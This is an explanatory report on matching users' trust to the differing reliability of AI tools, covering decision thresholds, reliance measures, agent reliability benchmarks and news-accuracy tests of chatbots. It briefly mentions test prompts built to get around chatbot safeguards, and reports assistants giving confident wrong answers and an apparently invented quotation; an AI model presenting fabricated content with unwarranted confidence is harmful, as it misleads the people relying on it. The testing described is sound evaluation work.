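# Trust calibration when AI systems differ in reliability

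## What trust calibration means

Trust calibration is the match between how much a person trusts a system and how reliable that system is. The idea comes from research on autopilots, industrial controllers and other automation, whose operators had to decide when to step in. It now matters to people who consult AI systems in medicine, law, the armed forces and other work where mistakes can have serious consequences, and many of them consult more than one. Suppose a hospital doctor uses two AI tools. Tool A looks for fractures on X-rays and is right in 95 cases out of 100. Tool B answers questions about drug interactions and is right in 65 out of 100. Both present their answers in the same format, and neither displays its record. The doctor needs an accurate opinion of each tool, because a general opinion of AI is of little use in deciding how much to trust either one.

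### Systems, trust and reliance

In this report, a model is the trained network. A product is what a user buys or opens, and it combines a model with instructions, tools and safeguards. "System" can mean either. Reliability is how dependably a system does its task. It includes accuracy, consistency, robustness, predictability and limited harm when the system fails, but the worked examples below use only accuracy to keep the calculations short.

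The same model can need different amounts of review in different products. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) tested four models on six document tasks typical of financial services. When the tool only did the task, it was 96.2% accurate but didn't show which answers were doubtful, so a reviewer had to read all of them. When the same models also had to cite a source passage and state a confidence for each answer, accuracy was slightly lower, at 94.8%, but only 49% of the output needed review. With this set-up, the errors that went uncaught stayed within a 1% tolerance in 17 of 20 configurations. Most of the documents were synthetic and cleaner than real ones, so the percentages would probably be worse in an office.

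Trust is also distinct from reliance. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, such as accepting an output, checking it or rejecting it. Drawing on social psychology, Lee and See argue that beliefs about a system shape trust, trust shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action if circumstances allow. Often they do not. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to engage it, or may be so sure of their own skill that they never consider using it. People can also rely on advice from someone they distrust, as when a bank customer follows an adviser's recommendation because it seems the best option available.

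A questionnaire about trust is weak evidence of what people will do with an AI system's next output. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants with higher trust scores followed the AI's advice more often, but the correlation was only .425, so the scores accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) reviews cases of people who say they trust a system but do not use it. It also describes a cross-cultural study whose participants reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones, but revised their judgements about equally after advice from either.

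Some philosophers object to saying that people "trust" AI systems. They hold that genuine trust requires a partner with goodwill or a sense of obligation, and that a person can rely on an AI system only in the way they rely on a chair. Everett and colleagues, who set out this view at length, answer that people treat AI systems as things to trust, whatever the correct analysis of the concept. The objection matters little for calibration, because a person's expectation about a system's performance can match or fail to match its reliability whether or not we call that expectation trust.

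Trust can also be expressed as a number. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), lay users rated their trust in each of fifteen AI predictions and estimated how accurate each prediction was. The two ratings averaged 0.70 and 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1, and they correlated at .87. It is therefore a fair simplification to say that a user "trusts a tool at 80%" when the user expects it to be right about 80% of the time.

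### Calibrated users and calibrated systems

When trust and reliability are measured on the same scale, miscalibration can be measured as the difference between them. *CRiDiT* (2026), which presents a testbed for trust calibration, subtracts the system's estimated trustworthiness from the user's estimated trust. A result above a set tolerance counts as over-trust, and a negative result of the same size counts as under-trust. *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* (Wong, Han and colleagues, 2025) graphs the same comparison, with actual trustworthiness on the horizontal axis, perceived trustworthiness on the vertical axis, and calibrated trust on the diagonal.

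Over-reliance and under-reliance describe single acts. Over-reliance is accepting wrong output, and under-reliance is rejecting correct output. Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite contrary evidence or without looking for any, can lead to over-reliance. But even a person with perfectly calibrated trust will sometimes over-rely. If tool A is right 95% of the time, a doctor who trusts it to exactly that degree and accepts all its output will accept five wrong answers in every hundred. Whether accepting everything is a mistake depends on the consequences of those errors.

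Confidence calibration is a property of the system, not the user. It is the match between the confidence a system attaches to its answers and how often those answers are right. For example, about 80% of the answers it marks "80% sure" should be correct. Good confidence calibration does not guarantee a useful signal. If tool B marked every answer "65% sure", its confidence could be perfectly calibrated, but the doctor would not know which 35 in every 100 answers to worry about. If tool B instead marked every answer "95% sure", a doctor who had learned to discount that figure and expect 65% would have well-calibrated trust in a badly calibrated tool.

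A reviewer who wants to check only the doubtful answers needs a tool whose stated confidence is higher on right answers than on wrong ones. Ahuja measured this with a score on which 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than chance. The tools averaged 0.52 when summarising genuine fund filings, so users would learn almost nothing from the confidence figure beside each claim. Wong and colleagues point out that computer scientists tend to measure the system's calibration while human-factors researchers measure the user's, seldom on the same task, so it is hard to tell how much improving one improves the other.

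### Why calibration on average is not enough

From experience, the doctor might form a vague overall impression that the tools are right about four times in five, and so trust both at 80%. Over an equal number of cases with each tool, the two together are right 80% of the time, so the doctor's trust is exactly calibrated on average, but it is 15 points too low for A and 15 points too high for B.

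Lee and See define calibration as the correspondence between trust and capability, and resolution as how finely trust tracks differences in capability. Resolution is poor when a wide range of capability produces only a narrow range of trust. The doctor's trust has no resolution, since it is the same for both tools despite the 30-point difference between them. A colleague who trusted A at 85% and B at 55% would be ten points too pessimistic about both, which is imperfect calibration, but would have excellent resolution and know which tool to worry about more.

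Specificity is the degree to which trust attaches to a particular component or aspect of a system. Lee and See distinguish functional from temporal specificity. Functional specificity is high when a person's trust reflects what each function or mode can do, rather than the capability of the whole system. Temporal specificity is high when trust follows changes in capability from moment to moment, rather than only the long-run trend. The doctor with one opinion of both tools lacks functional specificity. A doctor who kept an old opinion of tool A after an update changed its model would lack temporal specificity.

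The same problem arises inside a single product. One of Ahuja's four models was right on 92.7% of items across all six tasks, but on only 31.9% when the task was reconciling a closing balance with a list of transactions. A user who expected 93% accuracy on every task would have been calibrated to the model's average but would have greatly overestimated its accuracy on reconciliation. A single accuracy figure becomes less informative as a product takes on more kinds of tasks.

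### When to accept and when to check

How much any of this matters depends on the stakes, and a simple decision rule makes "high stakes" precise. Suppose that checking an output costs C, that a check catches every error, and that an error nobody catches costs L. If the tool is right with probability p, accepting its output unchecked carries an expected cost of (1 − p) × L. Accepting is the cheaper course only when that is less than C, or in other words when

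p > 1 − C/L.

The right-hand side is the accuracy a tool must exceed before its user can sensibly stop checking. When the stakes are high, meaning L is large compared with C, this threshold is close to 100%.

The table below compares the two tools over 100 cases each. The middle column shows the total losses when a check counts as a loss of 1 and an uncaught error as a loss of 10. With these values, accepting a tool's output unchecked is better than checking it only if the tool is right more than 90% of the time. Tool A makes 5 errors and meets this threshold, while tool B makes 35 and does not. The right-hand column repeats the calculation with an uncaught error counted as a loss of 100.

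| What the doctor does | Total cost if an error costs 10 | Total cost if an error costs 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Checks everything | 200 | 200 |
| Accepts everything | 400 | 4,000 |
| Accepts A, checks B | 150 | 600 |

At the lower stakes, telling the tools apart saves 50 compared with checking everything and 250 compared with accepting everything. At the higher stakes, the threshold rises to 99% and neither tool meets it, so the doctor has to check both even though they still differ in reliability.

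If an error costs 10, the doctor who trusts both tools at 80% judges both to be below the 90% bar and checks both, at a total cost of 200 instead of 150. If an error costs only 4, the bar is 75%, so the doctor accepts both, at a total cost of 160. Accepting A and checking B would have cost 120. Whenever the bar lies between 65% and 95%, a doctor whose trust is right only on average will either check A unnecessarily or miss errors by not checking B. Outside that range, the doctor handles both tools correctly despite misjudging their reliability.

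The size of the gap between trust and reliability is therefore a rough guide at best. The important question is whether both fall on the same side of the threshold for checking. At an error cost of 100, a tool that is right 98.5% of the time needs checking and one that is right 99.5% of the time does not, so misjudging reliability by one percentage point can lead the user to the wrong choice. This is one good reason to tolerate less miscalibration in riskier settings, as *CRiDiT* recommends.

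Similar rules exist in several fields. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), a paper on diagnostic tests, sets two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold and treat without further testing above the upper one. The test is worth its risks only between the two. Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, derives the same pattern for readers of scientific papers, who can ignore a paper, verify it or trust it. The upper threshold is the bar described above, 1 minus the cost of checking divided by the damage from an error. The lower threshold is the cost of checking divided by the value of a correct result. It also applies to AI tools: if a tool is right too rarely, even checking its output wastes time, and the user is better off ignoring it.

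The rule's weakest assumption is that checks catch every error. Kuhle's model allows for checks that catch only a fraction η of errors, in which case the bar becomes 1 − C/(ηL). With C at 1, L at 10 and a check that catches half of all errors, the bar falls from 90% to 80%. The lower bar justifies accepting more output unchecked, but only because checking is less useful. The output is no safer. Tool B is still worth checking at these figures, and a doctor who checks all 100 cases incurs a loss of 100 from the checks and, on average, another 175 from the errors they miss.

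η is probably lowest for the most reliable tools. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on AI output in high-loss domains, draws on evidence that human inspectors miss rare targets disproportionately often. As a tool improves, its remaining errors become rarer and harder to spot, so verifying its output properly can take more effort. For tool A at the higher stakes, checking is still worthwhile if it catches more than one error in five, but a tired reviewer who has seen forty correct X-ray readings in a row might not catch that many.

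The effort a check takes also varies. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) quotes one user who looks for reputable sources that agree with the AI, and another who reads the result through and looks something up only if it "seems off". The quick read takes less effort and surely catches fewer mistakes. Another user complained that having to check defeats the purpose of AI. That is true for some tools, if checking the output takes as much effort as doing the task unaided. Another wanted to know how often AI is wrong. Applying the rule requires that number, but few products display it.

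### Two measures of appropriate reliance

The rule above treats all of a tool's outputs alike. A doctor often has reason to doubt a particular output, because the X-ray is plainly ambiguous or an answer about a drug contradicts the patient's notes. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, distinguish random errors, which follow no pattern a user could detect, from systematic ones, which a user might learn to recognise. If all errors are random, and the only choice is between the AI's answer and one's own, the best policy is always to follow whichever is right more often. If some are systematic, a user who spots them can do better than either the AI or the user alone.

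To find out whether users manage this, a researcher has to know what they would have answered without help. Schemmer and colleagues therefore have each user answer first, then see the AI's advice, then give a final answer. They exclude cases where the user's first answer matches the AI's, because those cases don't show whether the user relied on the AI or on themselves. Relative AI reliance is how often users switch to the AI's answer when their own was wrong and the AI's was right. Relative self-reliance is how often they keep their own answer when it was right and the AI's was wrong. Both are proportions from 0 to 1, and a user who always judged the advice correctly would score 1 on both.

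Here is an invented set of 100 cases.

| Before the user sees the advice | Cases | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|
| User and AI both right | 50 | 50 |
| Only the AI right | 30 | 24 |
| Only the user right | 10 | 4 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 78 |

Relative AI reliance is 24 out of 30, or 80%. Relative self-reliance is 4 out of 10, or 40%. Alone, the user would have been right 60 times and the AI 80 times; together they are right 78 times. The AI has helped this user a great deal, but the user would have done slightly better by accepting all of its advice. Schemmer and colleagues count reliance as appropriate only when the pair outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone, so this user's reliance is not appropriate. Keeping 7 of the 10 right answers instead of 4 would have brought the total to 81 and met that standard.

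Leaving out cases where the user and the advice already agreed noticeably changes the result. An older method includes them when it counts how often users end up with the right answer after right advice. In the table, that is 74 out of 80 cases, or 92.5%. This rate is high mainly because the user already had the right answer in 50 of those cases.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) centres on the distinction between how often people follow advice and how well they choose when to follow it. The user in the table disagreed with the AI 40 times and gave way in 30 of those cases. Someone who gave way equally often but at random would have been right in 25 of the 40, on average. This user was right in 28, which shows some skill at telling good advice from bad. But following the AI every time would have yielded 30 right answers, so that skill was too slight to justify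 the ten refusals.

Actual users vary widely on both measures. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Those who saw the AI's advice without explanations switched to it in 30% of the cases where they should have, and kept their own answer in 72% of the cases where they should have. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) applied the measures to 223 dermatologists, who each judged 24 sets of images of skin lesions as benign or malignant. Their relative self-reliance was 85.6%, but their relative AI reliance was only 10%. The advice corrected 139 wrong judgements and spoiled 82 right ones, a net gain of 57 in about 5,350 judgements, which agrees with the reported improvement in accuracy of about one percentage point. In another 1,245 cases, the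 dermatologists kept a wrong judgement although the advice was right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), by contrast, participants overrode wrong advice only about 40% of the time.

Researchers have not agreed on a single measure. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance. Ten used the measures of Schemmer and colleagues, and another ten used an older approach that does not account for what the user would have answered alone. In 20 of the 22 experiments, the participants were novices rather than practitioners. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) points out that studies of trust calibration and studies of appropriate reliance also tend to measure much the same behaviour under different names, so a reported change in trust may be a change in how often people agreed with a machine. The two measures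 from Schemmer and colleagues require users to give an answer before they see the AI's advice. A doctor who reads the tool's output first gives no such answer, so a hospital that wanted these figures for its own staff would have to ask them to record their answers before they look.

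## How AI products differ in reliability

The doctor's two tools had fixed accuracy rates of 95% and 65%, but real products rarely have a single rate that holds for long. Reliability differs between products, and within a product it varies between tasks, between runs of the same task, and between versions.

AI products can differ widely in reliability. For the EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists at 22 public broadcasters graded four AI assistants' answers to the same news questions. They found significant problems in 30% of Perplexity's answers and 76% of Gemini's. The rate also varied by question. Excluding sourcing problems, 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had significant problems, compared with 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war. The assistants performed worst on fast-moving stories, intricate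 timelines and questions that mix fact with opinion.

Variation between runs means that a product answers the same question differently when asked again. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked several leading chatbots 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The chatbots answered many of the questions accurately but were clearly inconsistent in a handful of cases, including one in which a model stopped giving a coherent answer.

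A product's reliability can change a lot within a year. NewsGuard (2025), a company that rates news sources, regularly tests whether chatbots repeat false claims. According to The Decoder, Perplexity debunked every claim in the August 2024 test but repeated false claims almost half the time a year later.

A user can switch from a weak product to another, or avoid using a product for tasks it does poorly. Variation between runs and between versions is harder to handle, partly because users can't tell them apart. If a chatbot gives a new answer to the same question, the company may have updated it, or the same version may have happened to produce something different.

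### Four dimensions of reliability

Accuracy is the share of tasks a system gets right, usually from a single attempt at each. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, argue that this number leaves out most of what engineers in aviation or nuclear power mean by reliability. They derive four dimensions of reliability from the practice of those industries: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They then define twelve measures to cover them. They study AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps using tools such as a web browser or a booking database.

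Consistency is whether the agent does the same thing when it repeats a task under the same conditions. To measure outcome consistency, the researchers run each task several times and record the share of runs that succeed, p. Then

outcome consistency = the average over all tasks of (2p − 1)².

One measure of consistency gives a task a score of 1 if the agent succeeds every time or fails every time, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time. For example, suppose an airline's agent approves the same refund request in three runs out of five and denies it in the other two. Its success rate is 0.6, and the score is only 0.04. Other measures compare the steps the agent takes and the resources it uses, since an agent that costs fifty times as much on one run as on the next is hard to budget for.

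Robustness is how well performance holds when conditions change. Users phrase the same request in many ways, so one measure compares the agent's accuracy on the original instructions with its accuracy on paraphrases:

prompt robustness = accuracy on paraphrases ÷ accuracy on the originals, up to a maximum of 1.

An agent that is right 80% of the time with the original wording and 68% of the time with paraphrases scores 0.85, the second rate divided by the first. Similar ratios measure how much of its accuracy the agent keeps when a tool fails or when a database returns the same information in a different format.

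Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence gives warning of its failures. It has two parts, both familiar from the discussion of confidence above. For calibration, the researchers sort the answers into groups by stated confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

calibration error = the sum over groups of (the group's share of all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|.

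If an agent's answers average 90% confidence but only 55% of them are right, that group has a gap of 35 points. Rabanser and colleagues report 1 minus the error, so that higher is better. For discrimination, they pair every success with every failure:

discrimination = the share of pairs in which the success had the higher confidence.

This is the score that Ahuja used, on which 0.5 is no better than chance.

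Safety here means only that failures do limited harm. Consider two agents that manage files and are both right 80% of the time. One occasionally puts a document in the wrong folder, while the other occasionally deletes one permanently. Their accuracy is the same, but the second agent's failures do more harm. Rabanser and colleagues calculate a safety score by multiplying the share of tasks on which an agent breaks a rule by the average severity of those violations, then subtracting the result from 1. They keep this score out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still have an excellent average.

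### Two products that are both 80% accurate

Rabanser and colleagues argue that measuring reliability will remain useful as models improve, because two equally accurate products can fail in very different ways unless they are perfect. They accept that a perfect model would make these measurements redundant, since it would always be consistent and could truthfully state 100% confidence every time, but they note that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks.

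Suppose two products are each right 80% of the time. The steady product always succeeds on the same 80% of tasks and always fails on the rest, so p is either 1 or 0 for every task and its outcome consistency is 1. The erratic product fails each task one time in five, so p is 0.8 for every task and its outcome consistency is (2 × 0.8 − 1)², or 0.36.

A product that always fails on the same kinds of task is easier to trust correctly than one that fails unpredictably, provided the user can recognise those tasks. If a product gives wrong answers to every question about children's doses and to nothing else, a doctor will notice after a few cases and can then trust it fully on all other questions. If a product gets 80% of its answers right and its errors follow no pattern, even a doctor who knows its record perfectly can only trust each answer at 80%.

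The decision rule from the previous section shows how much this difference costs. Take 100 cases, where a check costs 1 and an uncaught error costs 10, as before. With the steady product, the doctor checks the 20 doubtful cases at a total cost of 20. The erratic product never reaches the 90% threshold, so the doctor has to check all 100 cases at a total cost of 100. Raising the cost of an error to 100 changes neither total.

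The erratic product has one advantage in that users can expose its mistakes by asking again. If a question has two possible answers and separate runs err independently, the majority answer from five runs will be right about 94% of the time. When the steady product is wrong, it will return the same wrong answer all five times, and a user who asked again for reassurance would become more confident in it. But asking again doesn't help once an agent has issued a refund or deleted a file.

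High consistency is not always desirable. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the website that carries the study's results, lists one agent that completed only 16.7% of its tasks but scored 0.80 on outcome consistency, above ten of the other fourteen agents. Its score was high because it failed most tasks every time. For some work, such as brainstorming, users want a different answer on each run.

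### What the Princeton study found

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent talks to customers and changes their bookings. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 τ-bench airline tasks, so the study used only the other 26.

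Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also gave it five paraphrases of the instructions, made its tools fail with a probability of one in five, and changed the format of the data it received. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. Another AI model, GPT-4o, checked the records and flagged broken rules.

Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months between the oldest and newest models, while overall reliability improved only a little. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and very small on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The researchers suggest that τ-bench's customer service tasks allow fewer ways to go wrong than GAIA's open-ended web tasks.

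Outcome consistency was weak throughout. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another attempt, even though the researchers had turned off the deliberate randomness in the models' output wherever the provider allowed it. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to solve a task and does not always use the same one. The measured scores may even be too high. With only five runs per task, an agent whose true score was 0.36 would average about 0.49, because it would sometimes succeed five times in a row by luck.

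Recent models were noticeably better calibrated, meaning that their average stated confidence was closer to their overall success rate. Claude models did best, though every agent was still overconfident on τ-bench. Discrimination, the ability to tell which tasks they would fail, did not improve on GAIA and got worse in some of the newest models. Newer models discriminated somewhat better on τ-bench, but for most agents a user who accepted only the most confident answers would have done no better than one who picked answers at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 offered a modest improvement over chance.

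The agents performed well despite broken tools and altered data formats. Paraphrased requests caused more trouble, and their effect varied widely between models. On τ-bench, most recent models lost little accuracy when requests were reworded, but on GAIA several lost a lot. Rabanser and colleagues think this is because a reworded request to an airline still leads to one of a few valid actions, while a slightly different reading of a research question can lead the agent to a different search, and the misunderstanding grows with each step. A user who found a product robust on routine requests could easily overestimate its robustness on open-ended ones.

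Newer models broke fewer rules, and most violations were of low or moderate severity. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

The researchers acknowledge several limits to the study. The two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do, and the study used only one software set-up for each, so a different set-up could change the results. The faults and format changes were a small sample of those an agent meets in use, so the high scores for handling them may not hold elsewhere. An AI judge, which can make mistakes, decided what counted as a violation. Turning off randomness probably made the agents look more consistent than they would be at settings chosen for the highest accuracy. The choice of measures and the equal weights in the overall score are also matters of judgement.

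Measured calibration also depends on the answer key. The agents' confidence looked much better calibrated on the 26 sound τ-bench tasks than on all 50. An agent that confidently gives a right answer looks overconfident if the key is wrong.

### Similar scores, different weaknesses

Rabanser and colleagues found wide differences between models on individual measures of reliability, so which model a user picks may matter. But the leading models from all three providers cluster together on overall reliability, which the researchers interpret as a plateau across the industry.

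The six highest-ranked agents on Princeton's tracker have similar overall reliability scores, from 0.84 to 0.87, but they differ more on individual measures. Their outcome consistency ranges from 0.69 to 0.87, their discrimination from 0.54 to 0.75, and their prompt robustness from 0.84 to 0.95. Overall reliability is the simple average of consistency, predictability and robustness, and outcome consistency makes up only a third of the consistency score. Outcome consistency therefore carries one-ninth of the total weight, so the gap of 0.18 between the best and worst of the six changes the overall score by only 0.02. Discrimination has no separate weight because predictability is scored with a single measure that combines it with calibration.

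The most accurate of the six agents succeeded on 80% of tasks, but its discrimination was only 0.54, so its confidence barely distinguished the tasks it had failed from those it had completed. The agent with the best discrimination, 0.75, succeeded on 74.6%. Their overall reliability scores were nearly the same, at 0.85 and 0.87. A user who has time to check only the doubtful answers may do better with the less accurate agent, while a user who intends to check everything would prefer the more accurate one.

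### Head-to-head tests on news questions

Tests of products the public uses are messier than benchmark studies, but they show the answers people get. In the EBU and BBC study, one of the largest, broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of four assistants 30 questions about current affairs, in 14 languages, in May and June 2025. The questions came from real audience searches and were not chosen to trip up the assistants. The 271 journalists who graded the 2,709 answers did not know which product each answer came from.

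In August 2025, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on false claims then circulating in the news. Some prompts were neutral, some assumed that the claim was true, and some tried to get around the product's safeguards (Axios, *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation*, 2025). The share of answers that repeated a false claim ranged from 10% for Anthropic's Claude to 57% for Inflection's Pi (Euronews, 2025).

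The table below shows percentages of answers for the four products that appear in both tests. Every column except the last comes from the broadcasters' study, and the columns for wrong facts and missing context are calculated from its published counts.

| Product | Any significant problem | Wrong facts | Poor sourcing | Missing context | False claims repeated, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
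| Gemini | 76 | 14 | 72 | 13 | 17 |
| Copilot | 37 | 18 | 15 | 23 | about 35 |
| ChatGPT | 36 | 20 | 24 | 10 | 40 |
| Perplexity | 30 | 16 | 15 | 10 | 47 |

The two tests rank the products in opposite orders. Gemini was the worst of the four in the broadcasters' test and the best in NewsGuard's, and Perplexity was the reverse. The rankings differ mostly because the tests counted different things as failures. Gemini did poorly in the broadcasters' test almost entirely because of its sourcing, since its answers often lacked links or cited pages that did not support them. It had the lowest rate of wrong facts, although the four products were close on that measure. In mid-2025, Gemini would have been a poor choice for someone who needed to cite a source and a fairly good one for someone who wanted to know whether a rumour was true.

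*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) argues that a claim about reliability is valid only if it comes with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence gathered under those conditions. By this standard, "Gemini is unreliable" is not a valid claim, because it includes none of the three.

The details of both rankings deserve little weight. The broadcasters asked each assistant to use the broadcasters' own material where possible, which most people don't do when they ask a question. NewsGuard's test was small. Its later *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) used ten false claims. If the August test also used ten, with three prompts for each, then Gemini's 17% and Claude's 10% are five and three answers out of 30.

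Chatbots did somewhat better in newer tests. NewsGuard's average for 11 products in January 2026 was just over 28%, down from 35% the previous August. Researchers wrote 30 questions for NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread since December 2025. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* that six chatbots handled these questions better than four search engines did. NPR also concluded that, depending on the product, people may need to be more cautious with the AI summaries above search results than with the chatbots.

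AI products also differ in how well they resist deliberate manipulation, whether by a user or by someone who plants false material where the system will find it. Rabanser and colleagues did not include such attacks in their study, so a high robustness score is evidence that a product handles ordinary rewording and faulty tools, but not that it can withstand an attack.

### Why one model can yield several levels of reliability

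Two products that run on the same model may share some errors but can still differ in reliability, because the model is only one part of each product. Pan and colleagues give the example of a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. The model presents the procedure as current, and a technician follows it and takes the wrong action. No single component has obviously broken down, and a better model might not have prevented the mistake.

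The Princeton researchers audited the software around their agents and discovered that every GAIA task involving an Excel file had failed because one software component was missing. The models may have been able to do those tasks with that component in place.

Access to sources also affects reliability. Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026), in *Risky AI*, asked three voice assistants to read out false claims. ChatGPT Voice did so 45% of the time and Gemini Live 50%, while Amazon's Alexa+ never did. *Risky AI* attributes at least part of the difference to the accurate news sources that a company can connect to its product.

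Reliability also depends on the company's policy on when a product should decline to answer. NewsGuard found that chatbots left 31% of its questions unanswered in August 2024 and none a year later, while the average rate of false claims rose from 18% to 35%. The EBU and BBC connect the two changes, since a product that attempts every question will attempt some that it can't answer correctly. Chatbots had also started to search the web by then, so the change in policy may not explain the whole increase.

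### When a product changes

Updates affect AI products unevenly, and averages over all products hide this. Between NewsGuard's 2024 and 2025 tests, Claude's rate of false claims stayed the same, while Gemini's rose from 7% to 17%. The BBC's tests, however, found that Gemini improved over part of the same period. The share of its answers with significant accuracy problems fell from 46% in the first round, in December 2024, to 25% about six months later, and the share with too little context fell from 36% to 5%. ChatGPT and Perplexity showed no improvement in accuracy in those tests.

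The BBC's comparison is rough because the questions changed between rounds and the first round used paid versions of three of the four products. Still, together with NewsGuard's figures, it suggests that an update can make a product better at one task and worse at another. A user who hears that a new version is "more accurate" therefore learns little about how accurate it will be on their own task.

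Published test results go out of date for the same reason. The broadcasters tested ChatGPT when its default model was GPT-4o, but OpenAI had replaced it with GPT-5 by 16 October 2025, days before their report came out. Pan and colleagues argue that evidence of reliability expires whenever the model, the documents it draws on or its tools change, and that someone should then retest the affected parts. This advice also applies to tests a hospital or law firm runs itself, but it is difficult to follow when a company changes a product without announcing it.

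### What fluent output hides

Users can see almost none of this in a single answer. The answer comes from one run of the current version, using one wording of the question. It doesn't show whether a second run would have agreed or whether rewording the question would have changed the result.

An answer's style offers little help in judging its reliability. The assistants declined to answer only 17 of the 3,113 questions in the EBU and BBC study. Several broadcasters complained that the other answers had the confident tone of a finished news article whether or not they were right. When the Finnish broadcaster Yle asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini's answer denied that this had happened and suggested that the user might be thinking of a science fiction film. Two astronauts had in fact spent just over nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned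 eight days. Perplexity's answer about a strike in Birmingham had a "Key Quotes" section with one altered quotation and another that appeared to be invented but had a source number.

Users can find some faults by opening the cited source or asking the question again, but these checks don't reveal every fault. For example, Perplexity's answer to a question from Czech Radio was that Czech law prohibits surrogacy, when the law neither prohibits nor expressly permits it. A reader who didn't already know that would have had no reason to doubt the answer.

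## How people learn how reliable an AI system is

Few AI products display their track record, so most users have to learn how reliable a system is by watching it succeed and fail. They usually learn more slowly than the evidence warrants, but a few visible mistakes can still lead them to choose a worse alternative.

### How far a result should change a belief

Suppose a doctor expects a new tool to be right 80% of the time. How far a run of results should change that estimate depends on how firmly the doctor holds it. The Beta-Binomial model, a standard model of learning from successes and failures, expresses firmness as a number of imagined past cases. If the doctor's belief is worth ten cases, it consists of 8 imagined successes and 2 imagined failures. The doctor adds each real result to the count, and the new estimate is the share of successes:

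expected accuracy = (imagined successes + observed successes) ÷ (imagined cases + observed cases).

If the tool gets 5 of its next 10 cases right, the estimate becomes (8 + 5) ÷ (10 + 10), or 65%. A doctor with a firmer initial belief, based on 80 imagined successes and 20 failures, would change their estimate less, ending at 77% after the same results. A small change in trust therefore does not by itself indicate poor learning.

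When a system is usually right, a failure changes the estimate of its reliability more than a success does. After 8 successes and 2 failures, one more success raises the estimate from 80% to 82%, while one more failure lowers it to 73%. The failure has four times the effect because it is more surprising. For a doctor who expected 95% accuracy, a failure would have nineteen times the effect of a success. Even a good learner would therefore lose some trust in a highly rated tool after its first error.

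### Learning at half speed

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) compared people with this model. The researchers asked 240 American adults to do three tasks with one AI assistant, whose answers they scripted to be right 30% of the time when spotting grammatical errors, 60% when planning a day's travel and 90% when answering questions about pictures. Each participant did ten rounds of each task, in one of six orders. In every round, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and the AI's, and estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time.

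To work out how far each estimate of the AI's reliability should have moved, the researchers needed to know how firmly each participant held it. Before each task, they asked participants what their estimate would be if the AI's next answer were right, and if it were wrong. A doctor who replied 82% and 73% would hold their estimate as firmly as if it were based on ten cases.

Participants moved in the right direction, but only 0.52 times as far as they should have under the model. At half the correct rate, the doctor who should have gone from 80% to 65% would stop at 72.5%. The figure was similar, from 0.47 to 0.49, under looser rules about which participants' answers to include. The benchmark depends on participants' predictions of how much one result would sway them. If they overestimated this, they would appear to learn too slowly when their only error was in predicting their own reactions.

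Slow learning matters most when the starting belief is far from the truth. If our doctor used a tool that was right in 3 cases out of 10, the model's estimate of the tool's accuracy after those ten cases would be 55%. Someone who learned half as fast would estimate 67.5%, more than twice the tool's actual accuracy.

Each extra point on a five-point scale of general trust in automation was associated with a starting estimate of the AI's accuracy 8.4 points higher, and people who knew more about AI also started out more optimistic. Two colleagues two points apart on that scale would begin about 17 points apart in their estimates. If both gave their starting beliefs the weight of ten cases and learned at half speed, they would still be about 13 points apart after watching the same ten results. These differences affect behaviour, because participants handed over more decisions when they thought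 the AI was more accurate. Among participants who thought the AI equally accurate, those who were more confident in themselves handed over fewer.

The experiment gave participants better conditions for learning than most users have. They found out immediately whether each answer was right, and the AI's accuracy on each task never changed. A doctor may not find out whether a tool was right for weeks, or may never find out.

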